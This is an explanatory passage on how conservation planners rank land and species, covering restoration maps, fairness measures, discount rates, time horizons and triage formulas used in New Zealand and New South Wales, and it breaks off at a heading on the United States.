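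The press release from IIASA, an Austrian research institute involved in the study, had been less cautious. In *Pinpointing high impact areas for ecosystem restoration* (2020), co-author Piero Visconti promised benefits "with negligible impacts on food production". The paper supports this only for scenarios in which farmers close 75% of the gap between their current harvests and what their land could yield without irrigation. That would be a huge change in farming, which the map can't bring about.

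It is reasonable to leave land rights to local planners, since nobody has reliable worldwide data on them, but the map still counts local people as lost profit and ranks their land accordingly. They then have to argue against a priority that others have already set in any later discussion. Fleischman and colleagues make this point about the timing of consultation, and promising local involvement doesn't answer it.

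Fleischman went further in an interview with Mongabay, saying that no scientist has any business deciding the priorities. This is harder to accept, because when governments chose reserves without a systematic ranking, they mostly protected land that nobody else wanted. A ranking can improve on that if it states whose goals it serves, but the title *Global priority areas for ecosystem restoration* does not.

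### Are global maps worth making?

In *Conservation needs to break free from global priority mapping*, Wyborn and Evans (2021) questioned the whole practice. They found more than 150 journal articles since 2000 that map or rank conservation priorities worldwide. They thought global maps had once been useful because the maps raised money and drew international attention to biodiversity. But most conservation decisions are national or local, and national climate and biodiversity strategies contain few maps.

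Wyborn and Evans also argued that a global map can include only what fits into a uniform data layer. This favours Western science over Indigenous and local knowledge and erases differences between places. Researchers keep making such maps because prestigious journals publish them, the media report on them and the attention brings in more funding. Wyborn and Evans wanted more local and regional studies, from which researchers could build a global picture.

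Chaplin-Kramer, Brauman and colleagues, including Strassburg and Visconti, replied in *Conservation needs to integrate knowledge across scales* that this was a "false dichotomy". They agreed that effective and fair conservation has to be rooted locally, but thought planners need information at every scale. Some problems call for a global view. For example, a planner in one country can't tell whether a species is safe elsewhere unless somebody combines local studies.

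The criticisms of global maps partly conflict. If governments rarely use the maps, as Wyborn and Evans suggest, the maps are less likely to drive people off their land. But they may still have an indirect influence, because an official can use a map to justify a plan without following it closely. Fleischman told Mongabay that whenever there is a call to plant more trees, India announces a new planting plan, often on land that Indigenous people also claim.

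### The 30% target

Wyborn and Evans suspected that governments' focus on how much area is protected was encouraging researchers to map which 30% of the Earth to protect. Governments have since adopted 30% as a target for 2030. The target also calls for equitable governance and recognition of Indigenous and traditional territories, but a percentage is much easier to measure. Hutchinson, Zito and McGowan (2025) warn in *Pathways for transforming biodiversity governance* that the percentage may encourage planners to rank "high-priority" sites by a few characteristics and neglect the rest of the target.

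Much depends on which places governments count toward the target. Besides parks, they can count other places where people manage land or water in ways that conserve nature. *Avoiding an impending collision in international conservation* argues that counting these places could help Indigenous peoples and local communities, but that excluding them from decisions about the new areas would repeat the inequalities of colonial conservation. Both papers describe a risk without measuring how often it has happened.

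*Combining socioeconomic and biophysical data to identify people-centric restoration opportunities* adds poverty and land tenure to a restoration map of India. Of 579 districts, 116 were in the upper half for both poverty and restoration potential. If the two were unrelated, about 145 would be, so poorer districts were somewhat less likely than others to have high potential. The pattern Schultz and colleagues found across the tropics therefore doesn't hold everywhere, at least before costs are added. Since most districts have mainly private land, the study recommends restoration that works alongside crops and grazing over projects focused on forests and carbon.

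Treating residents only as a cost also ignores what they contribute. According to *Land tenure regimes influenced long-term restoration gains and reversals*, Indigenous lands and land-reform settlements in Brazil's Atlantic Forest accounted for 95,568 hectares of lasting restoration between 1985 and 2022. Many of these communities had received little or no restoration funding. A cost layer based on lost farm profit would not count this restoration.

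### Putting fairness into the formula

Planners can also build fairness into the calculation. The simplest way is to limit how much any one country has to give up, and Strassburg and colleagues tested this by having every country restore 15% of its converted land. Compared with the unrestricted plan, biodiversity benefits fell by 28% and climate benefits by 29%, while costs rose by 52%. When they applied the 15% to every 2,500-hectare square instead, biodiversity benefits fell by 67% and climate benefits by 49%, while costs rose by 92%.

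These are large losses, and giving up 15% of farmland would hurt Nepal far more than Germany. The limits also don't address the question Fleischman's group asked, because a country could take its entire 15% from its poorest farmers.

A more flexible measure is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything. Suppose a reserve could cause losses in four villages. One plan takes 100 from a single village and nothing from the others, which gives a Gini coefficient of 0.75. Another takes 30 from each, which lowers the coefficient to 0 but raises the total loss to 120.

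A planner could add the Gini coefficient, multiplied by a weight, to the score. With a weight below about 27, the program picks the plan that puts the whole loss on one village, while a higher weight makes it spread the loss. The coefficient measures inequality, but the planner still has to decide how much extra total loss is acceptable to reduce it.

The choice of policy also depends on what the planner wants to equalize. *Efficient or Fair?*, a study of flood protection along the Rhine in Germany and the Netherlands, compared several formulas. Cost-benefit analysis gave the cheapest policy, and more equal policies cost more. An egalitarian formula, which spreads the reduction in damage evenly, gave the most equal result when the researchers measured the protection each area gained, while a prioritarian formula, which favours the areas that face the most damage, did so when they measured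 the damage that remained. A planner therefore could not choose between these two formulas using only the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality.

The result also depends on which groups are compared. *Assessing Social*, a study of fisheries management, measured equity as 1 minus the Gini coefficient of profits across the cod, herring and sprat fisheries. This would show if one fishery prospered at the expense of another, but not how the money was divided between boat owners and crew. In *A New Way to Measure the World's Protected Area Coverage*, Barr, Pressey and colleagues (2011) used a version of the Gini coefficient to measure how evenly protection was spread across nature rather than people, and reported that 73% of countries had protected their biodiversity inequitably.

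### Why plans go unused

Few plans include what local people say matters to them. Cobb, Nalau and Chauvenet (2024), in *Global trends in geospatial conservation planning*, reviewed 2,456 case studies and found that only 146, or 6%, included social dimensions. To count, researchers had to gather the information with local participation, tie it to places on a map and use it in the model. A cost layer based on fishing effort or farm income would not qualify, so some of the other 94% may still have considered people in some way.

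Of the 146 studies, 98 included people's preferences or priorities, 35 their values, 25 local knowledge and 8 their perceptions, with some studies including more than one. Researchers most often used interviews or asked participants to mark places on maps. In 28 studies, they didn't explain how they collected the information. Cobb and colleagues searched literature published up to July 2021. More than half of the 146 studies dated from 2015 or later, so the practice was becoming more common. Almost 60% of the publications in the wider review came from authors in the United States, Australia and the United Kingdom.

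Araújo (2025), in *Conflicting rationalities limit the uptake of spatial conservation prioritizations*, cites the 6% figure to help explain why governments rarely put such plans into practice. He distinguishes four ways of reasoning about a decision. Technical reasoning is about finding the plan that best meets the biodiversity targets, and economic reasoning is about finding the cheapest plan that does so. Social reasoning is about what communities need and will accept, and political reasoning is about finding a compromise that influential groups will support. Planning software handles the technical part and sometimes the economic part. Politicians and residents can see the result as scientists taking over a decision that isn't theirs.

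Araújo would keep the six usual stages of planning, from collecting data to managing the finished reserves, but involve the affected groups in each. They would help set the goals and limits before anyone ran the program, then compare several plans with different trade-offs. He admits this takes more time and money at the start, but expects it to prevent conflicts that would cost more later. He thinks this approach will be hardest in densely populated regions such as Europe and easier at sea, where public ownership means fewer competing claims.

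His article is a commentary and doesn't compare how often the two kinds of plan succeed. The Australian cases offer some support, since the Great Barrier Reef rezoning, which had two rounds of public comment, went better than the forest talks that excluded groups.

The forest talks also show a problem with Araújo's proposal that government leaders act as "deal brokers" between competing interests. If Clark's account of the electoral deal in the north-east is right, the government did broker an agreement there, and the agreement meant smaller reserves.

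## How does a tool weigh losses now against losses later?

The restoration map by Strassburg and colleagues also depends on a judgment about time, because they discounted 40 years of lost farm profit at 5% a year. Without discounting, a hectare's recorded loss of $3,430 would rise to $8,000, and the land would get a lower priority.

Two of the tools' settings concern time. The time horizon is the number of years over which a tool counts results, and the discount rate is how much less a result counts for each year it is delayed. Marxan's formula and the minimum set problem contain no dates, so planners who use them implicitly assume that an agency creates every reserve in the plan at once.

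### Four species today or ten in 40 years

To discount a result, a tool divides it by (1 + r)ᵗ, where r is the yearly discount rate and t is the number of years until the result arrives. Suppose an agency can secure 4 species today or spend the same money on a slower project that secures 10 species in 40 years.

| Discount rate | 4 species today count as | 10 species in 40 years count as |
|---|---|---|
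| 0% | 4 | 10 |
| 1% | 4 | 6.7 |
| 3% | 4 | 3.1 |
| 5% | 4 | 1.4 |

The two options tie at a discount rate of about 2.3%. An official who enters 3% because the finance ministry uses that rate for roads has chosen the 4 species, perhaps without thinking about species. The same formula appears in reinforcement learning, where engineers call the setting the discount factor.

Developers in England already apply a discount rate when they use the biodiversity metric, an official calculator of how much new habitat makes up for the habitat they destroy. In the guide from Natural England, the government's conservation adviser, the rate deals with the years a new habitat needs to reach its intended condition. If the rate were 3%, a wood that needs 30 years would count for about 41% of the same wood standing today. According to *Ecological Impact Assessment* (2025), a report prepared for one development,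 the tool has these waiting times preset, and any significant delay in creating the habitat lengthens them.

### For and against discounting survival

Money can grow while an agency waits, which is one of the older arguments for discounting. At 3% interest, a fund roughly triples in 40 years. If the price of saving a species stays the same, and species saved later count as much as species saved now, the agency should always wait another year and so will never spend anything. Discounting species at a higher rate than the fund earns prevents this. Counting the species that go extinct during the wait also prevents it, because no amount of money can bring them back.

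Another reason to discount is that the slow project may lose its funding or fail. If it has a 1% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 67% chance of lasting 40 years, and the agency should expect 6.7 species instead of 10. A 1% discount rate gives almost the same number. Entering the risk as a probability is clearer, though, because someone who thinks 1% is too pessimistic can then argue about the project's prospects rather than the worth of future species.

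Economists also discount because they expect later generations to be richer, so an extra dollar will matter less to them. This reasoning works for farm profits but works badly for wild species, which may matter more to people as they become scarcer.

Most people would rather have a good thing now than later, and a discount rate can reflect that preference. Costanza (2021) rejects this as a basis for public decisions. People differ in how patient they are, and they answer differently when asked about their own welfare and about society's. Many also care about future generations, so adding up private preferences doesn't produce a social one. The people who will live with an extinction in 2126 can't be asked. At a 3% discount rate, one extinction today outweighs 19 extinctions a century from now, which is hard to justify either to the people who would lose those species or for the sake of the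 species themselves.

A planner could discount costs at the usual rate and not discount species at all. This seems fairer to later generations, but it brings back the incentive to wait forever unless the tool also accounts for the species and habitats that will vanish in the meantime.

### How the horizon changes the ranking

Even without discounting, the length of the time horizon can reverse a choice. If the agency counts the years in which each species is secure, protecting the 4 species yields 200 species-years over a 50-year horizon. Protecting the 10 species yields 100, because they are secure for only the last decade. Over 100 years, the totals are 400 and 600. The ranking switches at a horizon of about 67 years.

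Many ecologists use a different measure, the probability that a species survives until the end of the horizon. Hartig and Drechsler (2008), in *The time horizon and its role in multiple species conservation planning*, compare a short horizon to a high discount rate, since nothing that happens after the horizon counts. They begin with a single species in a stable environment, where a chance x of surviving one year gives a chance xᵀ of surviving T years. An action that raises x also raises xᵀ for every T, so the horizon never changes which action is best. They suggest that this may be why planners have paid so little attention to the horizon.

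With two species, the time horizon does matter. Suppose there is only enough money to help one of two species, a toad in immediate danger or a fairly safe heron. Helping the toad raises its yearly chance of survival from 90% to 98%, while helping the heron raises its chance from 98.5% to 99.5%. The table gives the expected number of surviving species.

| Horizon | Help the toad | Help the heron |
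|---|---|---|
| 10 years | **1.68** | 1.30 |
| 50 years | **0.83** | 0.78 |
| 100 years | 0.35 | **0.61** |

Over 10 years the heron will probably survive without help, so money spent on it achieves little, while help raises the toad's chance of survival from 35% to 82%. Over a century the small yearly risks add up. The toad then has only a 13% chance with help, while help raises the heron's chance from 22% to 61%. The best choice changes from the toad to the heron at about 55 years, so an agency that uses 50 years, as triage programs have done, would help the toad, and one that uses 60 would help the heron.

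Hartig and Drechsler's own model is more flexible. A planner divides a budget between two species in any proportion, and each species' yearly survival rises with the money spent on it. They scored every division for horizons from 1 to 100 years, using three formulas:

- The sum of the two survival probabilities, which is the expected number of surviving species.
- The product of the two, which is the chance that both survive.
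- A sum that gives extra credit for an even result.

They also varied how survival responds to money. When each further dollar helps less than the one before, both sums favour an even split over short horizons and concentrating the money on one species over long ones. When every dollar helps equally, the plain sum always favours concentrating the money on one species, while the sum with extra credit for evenness favours different allocations at different horizons. In the case closest to the toad and the heron, where one species starts in a poor state and the other in a good one, both sums favour the threatened species over short horizons and the stable one over long horizons.

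The product ranks plans the same way at every horizon, because x₁ᵀ × x₂ᵀ equals (x₁ × x₂)ᵀ. Hartig and Drechsler warn against using it to avoid choosing a horizon. In the example, the product favours the toad even at 100 years, which gives about a 3% chance of keeping both species but a much lower expected number of surviving species.

They found a switch within 100 years for a fairly wide range of settings, and ecologists typically choose horizons of 30 to 100 years. Their model has only two species, which don't interact, and it keeps the yearly chances constant for the whole period, whereas real agencies can change course. A toad that survives for 30 years may benefit from a treatment that nobody has invented yet, and the 100-year column leaves out this reason to help it.

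But emergency measures that keep a species alive for longer also cost money. *Large-Scale Range Collapse of Hawaiian Forest Birds under Climate Change* describes birds that may need such measures while researchers work on long-term solutions such as releasing sterile mosquitoes. The longer the research takes, the more species need emergency help, and the less money remains for the research.

*Conservation Strategies for Orangutans* finds a similar turning point when it compares protecting forest with returning orangutans to forest that has none. It measures success by the area of forest with orangutans at the end of the time horizon. The best plan spends all the money on returning orangutans if the horizon is shorter than about 49 years, and all of it on protection if the horizon is longer. Protection is better over long horizons because each additional year adds a little to the expected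 clearing that protecting a hectare avoids.

A fixed horizon can also hide differences between plans. *Decision-Making for Land Conservation* (Buhler and Benson, 2024) simulated a population on invented maps 1,000 times over 100 years for each reserve plan. On the smaller map, the cheapest plan cost 199 and protecting everything cost 577. Both had a median time to extinction of "more than 100 years", because the population survived in at least half of the runs. But the population's average low point was 12.1 under the cheapest plan and 61.4 under full protection. A planner who looked only at the median would miss this difference, though the population under the cheapest plan would presumably be in more danger after year 100.

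Hartig and Drechsler conclude that science cannot determine the right time horizon and that planners should work it out with the people affected. Those people may well disagree with one another. *Accounting for Time Preference in Management Decisions* (2013), a study of invasive species, observes that two or three decades may be reasonable for damage to farming, while ecologists usually consider environmental damage over much longer periods. An agency that uses the farming horizon for the whole calculation leaves out much of the harm that concerns ecologists.

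### Buying reserves one at a time

Most agencies create reserves over many years, because they lack the money to buy everything and many owners don't want to sell. In the meantime, developers clear some of the sites. Static selection produces one complete plan at the start, while dynamic selection chooses sites step by step, taking account of which are for sale and which have already been lost.

Meir, Andelman and Possingham (2004), in *Does conservation planning matter in a dynamic and uncertain world?*, compared the two on 12 sites with 13 vulnerable bird species in the Columbia Plateau of the north-western United States. Three sites would protect every species if an agency could buy them at once, but they gave the agency ten years to buy. Each month there was a 0.5% chance that a site would come up for sale and up to a 1% chance that a site would lose its birds.

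Under the fixed plan, the agency bought only the three chosen sites, when it could. Under two simple rules, it assessed each site as it came up for sale. The richness rule counted how many unprotected species the site would add, and the other rule used the site's irreplaceability. The agency bought the site if it did better than a set share of the others. Setting that share is a judgment about time, because an agency that sets it high waits for better sites and risks losing the ones it has passed over.

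Meir and colleagues also used stochastic dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last month, to calculate a nearly perfect strategy. The simple rules always achieved at least 80% of its score. The fixed plan did worst in all but one case, partly because its sites might not come up for sale. If the 0.5% applies to each site separately, a given site has about a 45% chance of coming up for sale within ten years, and the chance that all three do is only about 9%.

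Meir and colleagues calculated the score as the number of species protected minus a cost of either 0.1 or 1.6 species for each site. At 0.1, a site that adds one species is worth buying, but at 1.6 it has to add two. A planner who copied the method would also need to decide how many species a site's price is worth.

The perfect strategy can't be computed for real regions, because there are too many possible situations once a region has more than about 20 sites. Meir and colleagues therefore compared the rules with each other on simulated regions of 1,000 sites and 100 species. Both simple rules beat buying whatever came up. They also almost always beat the fixed plan, which won only when many sites were for sale and the budget was large. To match the simple rules, the fixed plan would need updating every year, which Meir and colleagues thought unrealistic because such plans cost several hundred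 thousand dollars per region.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to planning, because the plan stayed fixed and a real agency would probably revise it after losing a key site. The irreplaceability rule also needs much of the same information as a plan. Meir and colleagues grant that a complete plan can be worthwhile where the government owns all the land or water. The Great Barrier Reef fits that description, since the Authority could put every zone into effect on the same day.

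Costello and Polasky (2004) studied the same problem, in which an agency cannot afford every site at once and may lose some to development while it waits. Sabbadin groups their model with that of Meir and colleagues as an early use of stochastic dynamic programming for reserves. According to Meir and colleagues, Costello and Polasky found that simple rules do worse when they ignore how likely each site is to be lost, and when there are more sites or more years to plan for. A good rule for choosing sites each year therefore needs a forecast of threats as well as a list of species.

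Given that forecast, planners must still choose where to spend first. *Pre-emptive conservation versus 'fire-fighting'* compares starting with heavily developed areas that will soon lose more habitat and starting with intact areas before they are threatened. Land prices affect the choice. Toth, Haight and Rogers (2011) built a model in which conservation purchases influence the land market, and found that it might be best to start by buying fewer and smaller parcels at high risk of development.

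An agency can also pay owners more than the market price so that they sell sooner. In the simulations by Meir and colleagues, having more sites for sale helped more than being able to buy more sites, so paying a premium could make sense. Speed matters even if the final protected area is the same. *Species Extinction Curves Under Emergent Spatiotemporal Land‐Use Processes*, another simulation study, found that creating reserves earlier saves more species, but that small reserves may only postpone extinctions. A target such as 30% by 2030 sets a deadline, but a map of the best 30% doesn't show which parts to protect first.

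The order can also become outdated as the climate warms, because species move and reserves become less suitable for them. *The climate adaptation problem in biodiversity conservation* (Gerling, Schöttker and Hearne, 2022) examines reversible investments, which let an agency give up old sites and put the money into new ones. This may protect more species over a century, but local people who accepted a reserve because it was permanent could reasonably object.

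### Ranking species by future threats

Red List categories mostly reflect past or current declines, so weights based on them favour species that are already in trouble. *The future-focused Proactive Conservation Index highlights unrecognized global priorities for vertebrate conservation* (Caetano, Murali and colleagues, 2025) ranks 33,560 land vertebrate species by the threats they are likely to face in 2050 and 2100, under a milder and a more severe warming scenario.

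The index combines four threats with five attributes that make a species more or less vulnerable:

| Threats across the species' range | Attributes of the species |
|---|---|
| Temperature extremes beyond the historical record | Size of its range |
| Cropland, pasture and towns | Body size |
| Invasive species | Number of young |
| Human population density | Share of its range under strict protection |
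| | Tolerance of habitats that people have altered |

The program converts each threat to a scale from 0 to 1, multiplies it by each attribute and adds up the results. It then averages the four threats and rescales the answer so that 1 marks the highest priority. If a lizard's attribute scores add up to 3 and its land-use threat is 0.8, land use contributes 2.4 before rescaling. If the land-use threat is 0, land use contributes nothing, however vulnerable the lizard is.

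Caetano and colleagues gave every threat and attribute the same weight in their main results. They acknowledge that any such weighting is arbitrary, and published software that lets users change it. They also tested the weights by setting one at a time to 0.1 or 10 while keeping the rest at 1. The weights for land use and population density affected the scores most. More weight on land use raised the median score in most scenarios, and more weight on climate change lowered it. In 2100 under severe warming, however, more weight on climate change raised the median, and the weight on land use made no difference. These tests show how the overall scores change, but a planner with money for 50 species would also want to know which species enter or leave the top 50.

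The resulting list differs a good deal from one based on present risk. The rank correlation between the index and the Red List categories was between 0.32 and 0.37, where 1 means the two put species in the same order and 0 means they are unrelated. Reptiles scored highest on the index, although amphibians are the most threatened group on the Red List. Near Threatened species scored about as high as Vulnerable ones. Deserts and other dry regions, including the Arabian Peninsula and northern Mexico, ranked much higher than their share of threatened species would suggest.

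Some of the differences come from two gaps in the index that Caetano and colleagues point out. The yellow-crested cockatoo is Critically Endangered, largely because of the pet trade, but it gets a low score because the index has no data on trade. The index also omits the fungal disease that has killed many amphibians, so it may underestimate the danger they face.

Another difference may come partly from a default setting. Species that the Red List has not evaluated scored about as high as Endangered or Critically Endangered ones, and Caetano and colleagues take this as further evidence that the unevaluated species are in danger. But the program gives every species outside the Red List the maximum score for intolerance of altered habitats. This may be a sensible precaution, and other studies have also found that poorly known species tend to be at risk. Still, part of the high score reflects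 missing information, and users who see only the ranking can't tell how much.

The software can also set the weights so that the index matches the Red List as closely as possible, and planners can then apply those weights to species without a Red List category. Caetano and colleagues didn't use this option for their ranking because it would have brought the judgments about present risk back into an index meant to add something new.

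The index's designers recommend using it alongside the Red List because they did not intend it for species that have already lost most of their population. A planner who uses both lists to divide one budget must decide how much weight to give a frog that may disappear within ten years relative to a lizard that will probably be safe until 2080.

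## How does triage rank species, and what did governments do with the rankings?

Triage ranks species by how much good the same money would do for each. An agency can therefore put a frog that may disappear within ten years on the same list as a lizard that will be safe until 2080. The best-known triage formula comes from economics.

### Noah's Ark

The American economist Weitzman (1998), in *The Noah's Ark Problem*, imagined Noah with an ark too small for every species. The size of the ark stands for the conservation budget. Taking a species on board stands for paying for a project, such as protecting its habitat, that improves its chance of survival. The formula gives Noah a list to work down until the ark is full:

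*priority = (distinctiveness + direct benefit) × gain in chance of survival ÷ cost*

Distinctiveness is how much a species differs from the others, and direct benefit covers the other reasons to value it, such as beauty or usefulness. Weitzman had already separated the two in *What to preserve*, which points out that people who say they want to save the whooping crane for diversity often mean that it is beautiful or majestic.

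The formula adds distinctiveness to direct benefit, so the two need a common unit. If distinctiveness is a count of genes, somebody must decide how many genes a crane's beauty is worth. Surveys could show what people would pay to keep the crane, but then somebody would have to put a price on the genes.

Weitzman proved that the best plan always gives full protection to a favoured group of species and minimal protection to the rest, with at most one species in between. Marginal Revolution's *Marty Weitzman’s Noah’s Ark Problem* (2019) retells an example in which one species has a 99% chance of surviving, another has a 1% chance, and the same money would raise either chance by one percentage point. Weitzman would help the safer species.

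Suppose each species has 50 genes of its own and the two share another 50. Helping the safer species adds about 0.5 expected surviving genes from its own 50 and about 0.5 more from the shared 50, because the rare species probably won't survive to carry them. Helping the rare species adds 0.5 from its own genes and almost nothing from the shared ones, which the safer species will very likely preserve anyway. The total gain is 0.995 for helping the safer species and 0.505 for helping the rare one.

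A planner who counts species instead of genes gets a tie, since either choice adds 0.01 to the expected number of surviving species. The ranking also depends on the money producing the same gain for both. If it raised the rare species' chance of survival by two percentage points, the rare species would rank first, 1.01 to 0.995.

*Conservation Priorities when Species Interact* (Courtois, Figuieres and Mulier, 2014) points out that the formula also ignores food webs. Suppose a predator's distinctiveness and benefit add up to 11, its prey's add up to 10, and cost and gain are the same for both. Weitzman's formula puts the predator first. But if each extra point of survival for the prey adds 0.3 points for the predator, and each extra point for the predator takes 0.1 from the prey, the prey comes first, with a score of 12.9 to the predator's 9.7.

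Courtois and colleagues add that Weitzman assumed each extra dollar buys the same gain. For threatened Australian birds, the cost of each further gain rises as the risk of extinction approaches zero. If costs rise like that, spreading the money over more species could do better than the extreme plan.

### The Project Prioritization Protocol

The formula that governments adopted has a similar structure. *Who Lives, and Who Dies* (Gilman, 2018) traces it to Hugh Possingham, the mathematician who co-wrote *Six Common Mistakes in Conservation Priority Setting*. Around 2000 he chaired a council advising the Australian government, which based its funding decisions on its list of critically endangered species. Possingham objected that if ten vulnerable species could be saved for $10,000 each and one critically endangered species for $1 million, an agency that chose the critically endangered one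 would give up the chance to save the other ten.

Richard Maloney of New Zealand's Department of Conservation asked Possingham's group for help. With Liana Joseph, a graduate student, they produced the Project Prioritization Protocol:

*priority = weight × benefit × chance of success ÷ cost*

The weight replaces Weitzman's terms for distinctiveness and direct benefit. The protocol also splits the gain in survival into how much a project would achieve if it worked and how likely it is to work, so that people can argue about each separately. The table shows who supplied each number when the Australian state of New South Wales used the formula.

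| Term | Meaning | Source in New South Wales | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | How much the species counts | Nobody, because all species counted equally | – |
| Benefit | The species' chance of survival with the full project, minus its chance without it | Panels of one to eight experts | 100 years |
| Chance of success | How likely the project's actions are to work | The same panels, or agency staff | – |
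| Cost | All management and monitoring in the project | Operational experts and agency records | 50 years |

An invented example shows how much each term matters. A parrot project has a benefit of 0.5, a 0.8 chance of success and a cost of $4 million, while a snail project has a benefit of 0.3, a 0.9 chance of success and a cost of $0.5 million.

| Formula | Parrot | Snail | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
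| Benefit × success ÷ cost | 0.10 | 0.54 | Snail |
| Without success | 0.125 | 0.60 | Snail |
| Without cost | 0.40 | 0.27 | Parrot |
| Full formula, parrot's weight 6, snail's weight 1 | 0.60 | 0.54 | Parrot |

The parrot ranks above the snail only if its weight is more than 5.4 times the snail's. If the weights came from the 1-to-5 scale for Red List categories, the parrot could never rank higher, because the largest possible ratio is 5. If the weights doubled with each category, the parrot would rank higher whenever it was at least three categories closer to extinction than the snail. Either scale would also count danger twice, because a species in greater danger usually has more to gain from a project, and the benefit figure already includes that gain.

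Working down a ranked list can also waste money. With a budget of 4 million, an agency would fund the snail and have 3.5 million left, which isn't enough for the parrot. Funding the parrot alone would raise the expected number of surviving species by 0.40 instead of 0.27. Possingham compares the choice to packing a knapsack that can hold only 20 kilograms, where the best load may not contain the item with the most value per kilogram. An agency with hundreds of small projects can usually spend the remainder on the next few, so it wastes less.

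In 2009 Joseph, Maloney and Possingham tested the protocol on 32 New Zealand projects. They compared the full formula with the same formula using equal weights, and with rankings by cost, species' value or threat status alone. Ranking by value or threat status alone was inefficient and led to fewer managed species. With equal weights the agency could fund 16 of the 32 projects. With weights for the species' value it could fund only 11, so it would manage five fewer species in exchange for a set it values more.

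### New Zealand

More than 3,000 species in New Zealand are imperilled in some way, and about 800 are at risk of extinction. In 2006 the Department of Conservation managed only 22% of its threatened species, often inadequately. Joseph, Maloney and colleagues (2008) argued for a new national approach in *Improving methods for allocating resources among threatened species*.

The department needed a project and a cost estimate for each species to use the formula, so its staff first wrote hundreds of plans. From these they drew up a draft list of 100 priority species, considering how urgent each case was, how cheaply the department could help and whether the chosen species represented the full range of the country's wildlife.

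According to Gilman, more than 500 threatened species were getting some management by June 2018, but only 93 were getting everything they needed to persist for 50 years. The department hoped to raise that number to 500 by 2025. The distinction between partial and full management matters because the formula calculates the benefit of completing the whole project. An agency that pays for half of the predator traps a bird needs may get much less than half of the benefit.

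The department also made a separate list of 50 well-loved species, including the kiwi, so that they would get help even if they ranked poorly. This meant nobody had to decide how much weight the kiwi deserved. The list shows which species get special treatment, but not how many others the same money would have secured. Giving the kiwi a stated weight in the formula would have shown that, but the department would then have had to defend the number.

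Gilman wrote that it would take decades to find out whether managing more species leads to more recoveries. The early figures count the species that receive care, so they measure the department's effort.

### New South Wales

New South Wales launched its version, Saving our Species, in December 2013. Brazill-Boast, Williams and colleagues, several of whom worked for the state agency that ran the program, describe it in *A large-scale application of project prioritization to threatened species investment* (2018) in enough detail to show where the value judgments are.

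The agency ranked 368 of the 917 threatened species the state had listed by August 2017. Most were plants, and the rest were 47 animals and nine fungi. The agency left out species that nobody knew enough about, species that needed no active help and species that range too widely for managers to protect at particular sites. It also left out species with less than 10% of their population in the state, since they were generally common elsewhere or other governments were coordinating their care. Kirkpatrick had used a similar argument to give lower scores to plants that also grow outside Tasmania.

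The agency aimed to secure as many species as possible, and defined "secure" as a 95% chance of having a viable population in the state in 100 years. It dropped the weights New Zealand had used for evolutionary distinctiveness and for living nowhere else.

In 2011 and 2012, 262 experts took part in workshops of one to three hours each. The hardest question they faced was how likely each species would be to have a viable population in 100 years if nobody did anything special for it. To help them, the agency offered a starting value based on the species' threat category. It also assumed a 95% chance with the project for all but 22 species. The starting values imply these benefits:

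| Category | Chance without the project | Chance with it | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Endangered | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Critically Endangered | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Although the formula had no weights, a Critically Endangered species started with 18 times the benefit of a Vulnerable one. The experts could change these starting values, and their final estimates differed from them by 0.15 on average.

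By these numbers, helping all ten vulnerable species in Possingham's example would raise the expected number of surviving species by 0.5 for $100,000, while helping the critically endangered one would raise it by 0.9 for $1 million. Helping the vulnerable species still achieves more than five times as much per dollar. But nine of the ten would probably survive a century without the money, so an agency that passed them over would expect to lose about one species rather than ten.

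The chance of success contains another judgment. For each action at each site, the experts estimated the probability that managers could carry it out, that it would reduce the threat and that the species would respond. The agency then multiplied all these probabilities. If every estimate is 95%, a project with one action has an 86% chance of success, while a project with ten actions has only 21%. The lowest score in the data was about 1 in 83,000.

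Multiplying the actions' chances of success makes sense if the project fails whenever any action fails. But the agency had also asked experts to include several populations where they could, so that a fire or disease would not destroy them all. Each extra site adds actions to the formula, and unless those actions are certain to succeed, they lower the project's calculated chance of success, even though the site is meant as a backup.

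Brazill-Boast and colleagues give the discount rate for costs as 1% a year in one sentence and 10% in the next. The 1% is probably correct, since they took the rate from the New Zealand protocol. A project that spends $100,000 a year for 50 years has a discounted cost of about $3.9 million at 1% and $1 million at 10%. A project that spends nearly everything in the first year would cost about the same at either rate, so the choice of rate can decide which project ranks higher.

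Differences in cost dominated the ranking. The cheapest project cost about $17,000 over 50 years and the most expensive $23.5 million. Brazill-Boast and colleagues found that cheap projects tended to rank high, while neither benefit nor chance of success was significantly related to the final score. Only three animals reached the top priority band, compared with the nine expected if animals had been spread evenly across the five bands.

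| Species, in order of priority | Total cost per year (Australian dollars) |
|---|---|
| First 100 | 483,000 |
| First 200 | 1.82 million |
| First 300 | 4.94 million |
| All 368 | 9.82 million |

The last 68 species in the ranking cost almost as much as the first 300. This is the strongest practical argument for ranking by cost, because an agency that started with those 68 would spend nearly half the money on fewer than a fifth of the species.

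The agency sorted the projects into five bands because their exact ranks were uncertain. When staff reran the calculation 10,500 times with slightly different inputs, the likely position of a typical project spanned about 60 places. The agency published the bands online, along with a summary of each project and maps of its sites. A resident can look up a local orchid and see which threats the agency plans to tackle, but would need the experts' estimates to find out why the orchid is in a low band.

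Brazill-Boast and colleagues write that the size of the budget depends on values, but that how to divide it "can and should be answered in an objective way". This overstates the formula's objectivity, because before ranking any projects the agency had chosen to count species equally, to count only survival within the state and to look 100 years ahead. With the New Zealand weights, the same expert estimates could have produced a different list.

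Besides rank, the agency also considered local volunteers, a species' role in its ecosystem and links with other government spending. It kept funding projects whose rank had fallen, because stopping early could waste what it had already spent. These are sensible reasons, but the published bands don't show how much they affected its decisions.

The ranking may have mattered most as a way to ask for money. The state committed 100 million Australian dollars for 2016 to 2021, and Gilman reports that managers used the costed plans to argue for the funding. That is 20 million a year, about twice the average yearly cost of all 368 projects. The money also had to cover other work. *Quantifying the impact of uncertainty on threat management for biodiversity* describes a programme that includes whole ecological communities and major threats, with almost 450 species in the ranking by then. Still, the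 ranked species faced a less severe shortage than the word "triage" suggests.

The agency planned to fund complete projects for more than 300 species between 2017 and 2021. Under the previous programme, only 49 species received all their priority actions between 2007 and 2011. Brazill-Boast and colleagues concede that the extra money makes it hard to judge how much of the improvement came from the ranking.

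### The United States

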